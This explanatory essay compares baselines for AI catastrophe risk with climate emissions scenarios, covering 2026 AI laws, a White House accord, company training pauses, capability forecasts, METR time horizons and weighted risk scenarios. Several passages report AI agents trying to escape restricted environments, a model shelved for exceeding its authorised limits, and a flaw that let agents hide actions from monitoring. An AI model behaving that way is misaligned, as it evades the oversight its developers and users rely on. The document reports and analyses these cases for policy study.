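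New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A December 2026 baseline should include the Act because the legislature has already passed it, even though it has no enforcement record yet. The Act may also have effects outside New York. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) notes that Virginia plans to ask AI companies for the reports they give to New York's financial regulator and the EU's AI Office.

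There is still no comprehensive federal law, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### Voluntary commitments

The most prominent voluntary measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes his AI business. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of checks:

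- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes faults;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits.

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. None of these deadlines has passed, so nobody can yet tell whether the companies will meet them.

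The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump calls it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that ignored it might face embarrassment, or an FTC case if it had advertised its compliance, but no court could punish it for breaking the accord itself.

In June the president also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices in October for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for. The practices include limiting what agents can access and keeping monitoring systems out of their control.

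Company safety frameworks are harder to classify. In these documents, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will use if it finds them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but each company chooses its own commitments and can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a reason.

### Pauses and reversals

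In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted valuable work because of warning signs. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

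OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training of its most capable models altogether. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

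This is good evidence against a baseline in which companies ignore every warning, because an idle training programme is expensive and gives rivals time to catch up. The delayed release also supports Dean Ball's expectation that companies would hold back a model they knew to be dangerous, though he had a far greater danger in mind.

The evidence is weaker against Cotra's scenario, because the companies in it already fix the faults they can see. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the software flaws the agents found. Such fixes limit what an agent can reach, but they don't change what it would do if it got out.

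Outside reviewers also found gaps. Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems for safety, reported in October that OpenAI's agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Other decisions weakened safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). SB 53, which had been in force for nearly two months, did not prevent the change.

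Yet Anthropic paused some of its work that summer, after it had dropped the pledge. A written promise, or the lack of one, is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do. An analyst who included the pledge in a baseline in January would have been wrong by March, and if they then assumed that Anthropic would never pause, they would have been wrong again by August.

The president has also refused to slow AI development. In September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that he later vowed never to "stifle" AI. His refusal makes new federal restrictions less likely, but it does not repeal any of the laws above.

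### Sorting the list

In the table, a measure is "lasting" if undoing it would take new legislation or a court ruling, and "easily reversed" if one company or official could drop it.

| Item | Binding or voluntary | Lasting or easily reversed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties and powers over general-purpose models | Binding | Lasting | First information requests sent |
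| State frontier-AI laws | Binding | Lasting, unless Congress overrides them | California's in force; New York's starts in January |
| General consumer and nuisance law | Binding | Lasting | Lawsuits undecided |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Easily reversed | First deadline on 31 December |
| Federal scheme for examining models and guidance on incidents | Voluntary | Easily reversed | Companies may use them or not |
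| Company safety frameworks | Binding in California once published, but companies choose the content | Easily reversed | Anthropic removed its pledge to pause |
| Training pauses | Voluntary | Easily reversed | OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | Easily reversed | OpenAI dropped the planned October release |
| President's refusal to slow development | A political position, not a law | Easily reversed | No sign of a change |

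The two IEA scenarios suggest two ways to turn this list into a baseline. Under the stricter rule, the baseline includes only the first three rows and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. The pauses, like an expired subsidy, have no future effect.

The broader rule would also include the accord and assume that companies keep their frameworks about as strong as they are now. It might include formal proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reports that in September, 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and China issued the third version of its AI safety framework. These could count as signs of where policy is heading, though the call doesn't impose any controls by itself.

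The pauses would belong in a separate assumption about spontaneous response. An analyst might assume that companies pause for a few weeks after each embarrassing incident and then resume. That seems to fit the events of 2026, but the evidence comes from only two companies over a few months.

Extending the laws into the future is also harder for AI than for coal, because AI models change far more quickly than power stations. A coal power station in 2040 will produce carbon dioxide in much the same way as one today, so a rule written for today's stations will still fit. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with 10²⁵ operations, those models will fall below the threshold even though nobody has weakened the law.

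### Testing a rollback

The most obvious rollback would be a federal law that overrides state AI laws. So far the federal government has tried an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

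Pressure can still weaken or block state AI laws without a federal statute. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's AI company and the Justice Department. In Utah, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that a frontier-AI bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

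Companies may push for a rollback too. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. Under the draft, the government could have asked a court to block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would update the override and reconsider the thresholds (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

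The November elections made a sweeping federal override of state laws less likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Democratic sponsor is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The election result therefore does more to protect existing measures than to clear the way for new ones, and a current-policies baseline should not include the rewritten bill until it becomes law.

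A reasonable rollback case would remove the state frontier-AI laws, let the accord lapse and allow companies to weaken their frameworks. The EU's powers and general consumer law would remain. A harsher case would also have the EU postpone or weaken its rules for general-purpose models, as it has already postponed those for high-risk uses.

### From a list to a probability

A climate analyst can measure the effects of most policies on a list in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Closing the coal station in the earlier example saves 50 million tonnes. A subsidy for heat pumps saves some other amount, and the analyst can add the two after allowing for any overlap. A climate model can then convert the total into degrees of warming. Both estimates will contain errors, but people can later check them against fuel sales and electricity output.

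AI has no such unit. To estimate how much mandatory incident reporting lowers the risk, an analyst would need to know how often a serious warning comes before a catastrophe, whether the company would notice it, and whether the regulator would understand the report and act in time. Nobody has measured any of these for a system that could take over the world. Reports are easy to count, but an increase could mean that companies have become more honest or that their models have become more dangerous.

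Days of paused training are also easy to count. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year, although they stopped different kinds of work. But the number of days doesn't measure how the pauses affected the risk of catastrophe, because a delay helps only if people use it to learn or build something that makes the next model safer. People even disagree about whether some measures raise or lower the risk, since a careful company that pauses could let a careless one take the lead.

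Researchers can measure some smaller effects. They could run the same agents with and without a new control and compare how often the agents escape. If escapes fell from 20 in every 100 runs to 2 with the control, it would have reduced the rate by 90% for those agents in those tests. The result might not hold for a more capable model that recognised the test.

The table shows that a scenario with no response no longer describes the actual world. Anyone who presents one as a forecast in December 2026 has left out laws, lawsuits and pauses that have already happened. But two people could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about how much the measures reduce the risk. If both put the risk without any response at 20%, one could think the measures lower it to 19.8% and the other to 10%, and no existing measurement would show who was closer.

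## Whether AI projections have run too high, as emissions projections did

Nobody can yet measure how much laws and pauses lower the risk from AI, but people can check old forecasts of AI capabilities, which is the closest equivalent to checking an emissions scenario. RCP8.5 ran too high because emissions, which drive warming, grew more slowly than it assumed. Capability is the corresponding driver in AI, so if AI projections had the same fault, systems would be improving more slowly than forecasters expected. So far, some forecasts have been too high and others too low.

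### Cautious forecasters expected too little

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists in fields such as AI or climate, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions. The tournament included a question on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%.

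AI systems also beat expectations on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given the four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. An unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but four misses in the same direction suggest that both groups underestimated the pace of progress. The misses may share one cause, since anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have missed all four.

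The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of all new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

A later panel made a similar mistake about AI. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

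The forecast for 2026 was too low, but that result is weak evidence that AI made five years of progress in a few weeks. The benchmark's problems change over time, and a model could score lower on a later set. A reader also commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, luck alone could easily move a score by 12 percentage points.

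### Forecasters who expected rapid progress did better

A survey at the start of 2025 is more useful for judging whether people who warn of catastrophe overestimate AI than forecasts from experts who underestimate it. Three-quarters of the survey's 421 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, above 10%. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the respondents' median forecasts with what had happened by the end of the year.

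| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
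| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents overestimated only one of the five benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

Some individuals were much too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several failures, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize.

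The best-known overestimate is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, compares the pace of real progress with the scenario's pace for each measurable prediction. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

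Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than in the scenario, where the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. However, OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

The 65% figure is an average across categories, which the authors used because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, uses 75%. The higher figures don't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the authors had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The authors also graded their own predictions, though they published the individual grades.

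*AI 2027* was therefore too fast, but its error was smaller than RCP8.5's error on coal. Coal use grew less than half as much as RCP8.5 required in the decade after 2015. It is also debatable how far *AI 2027* was a forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland expected AI to match the best human programmers around 2030, so the scenario was faster than the future he thought most likely.

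The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, but in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. These dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not forecasts of what governments and companies will allow.

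Both groups also overestimated public attention to AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this their biggest predictive error, and the survey respondents' forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's main problem was more than three times the actual figure. This counts against the usual complaint that people who warn about AI imagine a world that doesn't react, although public attention is only one kind of response and doesn't by itself make AI safer.

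### What METR's time horizon measures

Many forecasts of AI capability rely on a measure called the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do the same tasks. The time people need is the measure of difficulty. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

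log-odds of success = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *t* is how long a task takes a person, and *β* is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the log-odds are zero and the model has a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster, so it doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Nor does the model have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

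*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days after changing its set of tasks, and other recent estimates are around four months. The horizon grows 8-fold in a year if it doubles every four months, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven.

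The January change shows how much the trend depends on which tasks METR uses. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the growth look faster.

The latest horizon estimates are unreliable because the tasks are too short to measure the best models. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model solves 75% of them. Its 50% horizon is then longer than any task in the set, and METR can only estimate it by extending the curve, which makes the result very sensitive to the slope. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.8 each time task length doubles, the horizon is about 41 hours, but if they fall by 0.5, it is about 73 hours.

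Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the horizon's rapid growth between 2 and 30 minutes may have come from measuring progress by task length.

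Another problem is that METR's original tasks have clear goals and answers a computer can check, unlike most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those projections implied. If that continues, the benchmark could be accurate for its own tasks but a poor measure of what AI can do in real research. But the comparison covers only a few months, and the trend comes from one company.

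METR has tried to deal with both problems. Its newest results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), include much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

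### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Judgment matters because the fastest projections depend on AI taking over AI research and improving itself.

In early 2026, AI's contribution to research was growing more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, but its team had since concluded that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had thought. Anthropic's estimates in the autumn were also below a twofold speedup. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model.

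On 5 November METR published a higher estimate, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its main finding was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Allowing for other uncertainties, it put the true speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

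Zvi concludes that this is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison is rough, because the scenario's figure of 1.9 covers only software research, while METR measured the improvement in models from all causes. Still, it is now hard to argue that AI has had no large effect on the pace of AI research.

The figure has several weaknesses. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, which is where AI has improved most, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the finding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the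 redactions on the grounds that the details could help other companies go faster.

A one-time doubling of research speed is also different from acceleration that sustains itself. Suppose one doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then take less than 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months in total, so progress becomes explosive within five years. But if AI makes research twice as fast once and each doubling then takes six months, progress is quick but steady. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, each doubling could take longer than the last.

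One estimate of the speed-up can't distinguish between these cases, and the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 during the autumn doesn't help much. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 in between, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included unreleased models. All three figures are within METR's confidence interval.

Other evidence suggests that the process still depends on people. Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, and McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them 12 times as productive, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the real gain were several times smaller, something other than staff's working speed, such as waiting for experiments to run, would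 still be holding research back.

The speed-up could still continue. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. It also saw signs that AI would soon do more research on its own.

### Capability forecasts do not test the harm

Even a perfect record on capability would leave the chance of catastrophe open:

overall risk = chance that AI becomes capable enough × chance of catastrophe if it does

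Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will be capable of taking over the world by 2035, and a 10% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is 3%. If progress is faster than expected and they raise the first number to 60%, the risk doubles to 6%. But if the second number should have been 1%, the risk would be 0.6%, and if it should have been 50%, the risk would be 30%. Nobody can tell from the forecasts above which number is right. Similarly, nobody could work out how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide from even a perfect forecast of emissions.

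Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, which is a good reason to take her forecasts of next year's benchmarks seriously. But her argument about AI takeover depends on whether training teaches AI systems to deceive people and seek power, which no benchmark in the survey tested.

The tournament results support treating the two questions separately. Specialists were more worried than superforecasters about long-run threats from AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's mind. The specialists had also forecast AI benchmarks more accurately, but this gives only weak support to their view of the danger, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. That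 finding is only a limited test, because the short-term questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

If emissions grow more slowly than projected, the planet will be cooler in 2100, but if the danger from AI begins at a certain level of capability, slower progress only postpones it. At 75% of the expected pace, a level forecast to be four years away would arrive after five years and four months. The extra 16 months would reduce the risk only if people used them to make AI safer or to decide not to build it.

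The two numbers in the formula are partly linked, because faster progress would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes. Rohin Shah, for example, thought disaster was far more likely if AI improved suddenly. Evidence about whether progress is accelerating can therefore change someone's view of the danger, but only if it comes with an argument about what people would have done with the extra time.

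Forecasters can estimate capability and harm separately. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted both how much AI progress would accelerate and what would happen to society if it did. People who disagree about the risk can then at least see whether they disagree about the technology or its consequences.

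Some questions in the 2025 survey came closer to measuring danger. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high" that year, its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it, and the people most worried about AI had again guessed too low. But the rating describes what a model could help someone do, not how likely anyone is to make such weapons or how likely an AI system is to pursue that goal by itself.

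## Giving risk for several scenarios instead of one default

A single figure for the chance of AI catastrophe does not show how much of the risk depends on what people will do and how much on how dangerous AI would then be. Climate scientists had the same problem with projections of warming, and in 2001 they argued publicly about how to deal with it.

### The argument of 2001

The IPCC projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. The top of its previous range had been 3.5°C. The new range came from the SRES scenarios, which had no probabilities, so nobody could tell from it whether 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one. The IPCC had also warned that the spread of the scenarios did not represent their likelihood. The IPCC (2007) later acknowledged that some of the combinations behind high emissions, such as rapid growth in both population and income per person,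 seem less likely than others.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), Schneider argued that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. If users have to supply their own odds, they might pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely, whereas experts have techniques for controlling the known biases in such judgments.

Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the SRES, took the opposite view in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely, because human choices can't be assigned probabilities the way physical quantities can. Emissions in 2080 depend on decisions nobody has made yet, whereas climate sensitivity has a true value that better measurements can estimate more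 precisely.

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and two colleagues (2004) accept statistical estimates of climate sensitivity, including one based on temperature records since 1856. They find similar estimates less convincing for population, income and technology, because the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. They also warn of "misplaced concreteness", the habit of treating a number that stands for an abstract idea as if it were a fact about the world. For example, readers may mistake a committee's guess of a 15% chance for a measurement.

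Other researchers estimated the odds anyway. According to the IPCC's 2007 account, one group put the 90% limits for warming at 1.1 to 4.5°C, and another at 1.7 to 4.9°C. Both upper limits are roughly a degree below the IPCC's 5.8°C, so including odds would have made the top of the IPCC's range look less alarming.

The difference between physical and human uncertainty is one of degree. The IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities*, part of its 2001 report, points out that nobody can fully test a climate forecast without performing the experiment on the real Earth. Scientists' confidence in such forecasts is therefore partly a degree of belief, based on simulations and tests of the models' components. The IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods* reports that some analysts would avoid giving numbers until there is empirical evidence. Applied strictly, that rule would also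 forbid any estimate of the danger from a superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

Odds on human choices are also easier to defend over short periods. Forecasters regularly give probabilities for elections and new laws, and others can check their accuracy within a year or two, which is too soon to check a forecast for 2100. Many AI warnings concern the next decade, so Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection to such odds has less force for them than for the SRES scenarios.

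### Two remedies from climate research

One remedy is to estimate the odds openly and use them throughout the calculation. For *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019), Ho, Budescu and colleagues collected experts' judgments about future emissions. One co-author was Detlef van Vuuren, whose 2011 paper on the RCPs attached no likelihood to any of the pathways. The 2019 paper notes that expert judgments may suffer from groupthink and an inability to appreciate long-term processes.

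Rennert and colleagues used probability-weighted projections to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In this kind of calculation, an analyst draws a possible future for population, income and emissions. Coal-heavy futures come up only as often as the probabilities the analyst has assigned to them. The analyst works out the warming and damage in that future, then adds a tonne of carbon dioxide and records how much the damage grows. The social cost is the average increase in damage over thousands of draws.

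Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra tonne of emissions does $50 of harm in a low-emissions future, $150 in a medium one and $300 in a high one. If the chances of those futures are 30%, 60% and 10%, the social cost is the weighted average, $135. An analyst who used only the high-emissions future would report $300, more than twice as much.

The other remedy is to report harm by degree of warming. The American damage function that takes temperature as its input does this, as does the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram, in which colours shade from green to red as concern grows. An agronomist can then say what 3°C would do to maize without predicting coal use, and an energy analyst can estimate how likely 3°C is. When the scenario designers lowered their highest emissions pathway in 2026, only the estimate of likelihood had to change.

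The separation isn't perfect, because the harm at 3°C also depends on how well people prepare, as EPA's estimates for roads showed. A government deciding what to spend still needs both estimates, but it can at least see which experts to ask about each.

### The weighted sum for AI

For AI, the equivalent of the harm at 3°C is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if a stated scenario comes about. Overall risk is the sum, over all the scenarios, of each scenario's probability times its conditional risk:

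overall risk = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of a scenario, *r* is the conditional risk in that scenario and *n* is the number of scenarios. The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

Each scenario has to stand for a group of similar futures. According to the IPCC, Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme argued in 2004 that a single detailed climate scenario has almost no chance of happening exactly, because the number of possible futures is infinite, but that people can judge one group of futures more likely than another. Similarly, it makes little sense to give odds on *AI 2027* happening exactly as written, but someone could give odds on the broader possibility that companies race while governments do little.

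Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) divides the risk of an AI takeover by the level of political will to prevent it. The table uses a similar division, but its scenarios and numbers are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement to slow down | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |
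| Strict national rules | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points |
| Serious effort by companies alone | 45% | 30% | 13.5 points |
| Almost no effort | 15% | 60% | 9 points |
| **All scenarios** | **100%** | | **27.5%** |

Someone who quoted only the "almost no effort" scenario would report a risk of 60%, more than twice the overall figure. People made this mistake with RCP8.5. An optimist could make the opposite mistake by quoting only the 5% risk under an international agreement, which is less than a fifth of the overall figure.

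Quoting the worst scenario also gives a misleading idea of where the risk comes from. "Serious effort by companies alone" has half the conditional risk of "almost no effort" but is three times as likely, so it accounts for almost half of the total risk. Cutting its conditional risk by a third would lower the overall risk by 4.5 points, compared with 3 points for the same proportional cut in the "almost no effort" scenario.

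The overall risk depends considerably on the weights. Moving ten points of probability from "almost no effort" to "strict national rules" would lower it from 27.5% to 23%. The next table keeps the same conditional risks and compares three sets of weights, listed in the order of the scenarios above.

| Weights | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Hopeful: 30%, 40%, 25%, 5% | 18% |
| Original: 10%, 30%, 45%, 15% | 27.5% |
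| Gloomy: 5%, 15%, 40%, 40% | 38.5% |

The weights alone can therefore change the estimate by a factor of two, though a disagreement about the technology could change it more. If every conditional risk were a tenth as high, even the pessimistic weights would give an estimate below 4%.

Treating all four scenarios as equally likely also gives 27.5%, but only by coincidence. If an author split "almost no effort" into two versions, each with a 60% risk, and a reader again gave every scenario the same weight, the total would rise to 34% even though nothing about the world had changed. Schneider saw this danger in leaving users to supply their own odds.

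### What should define an AI scenario

Political will cannot be measured the way global temperature can, so the scenarios would work better with conditions people can check, such as whether a company needs a licence before it trains its most powerful models. Otherwise, two forecasters could both give "strict national rules" a 30% chance while imagining very different rules.

Scenarios can also differ in ways other than the amount of safety effort. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* varies whether AI research automates itself and speeds up, and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. It describes five scenarios, each with two endings, so that governments can test policies against them.

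Its "Plateau" scenario has two endings with very different levels of harm, so a reader can't judge the risk from the label alone. In both, AI progress levels off by late 2026, and a leading company gambles on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave and people have time to adapt. In the other, it succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and by December 2027 a research collective has removed the safeguards that kept people from retraining that model for harmful uses. A wave of automated hacking follows.

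The probabilities given to each scenario also need updating as evidence arrives. AI progress had not levelled off by the autumn of 2026, so anyone who had given "Plateau" a high probability should now lower it.

Scenarios can also change partway through. A comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown, notes that the project expects the treaty to collapse eventually. The arms race would then resume, so the slowdown helps only if alignment research gets ahead of other AI research in the meantime. A risk estimate conditional on an international agreement therefore has to include the years after the agreement ends.

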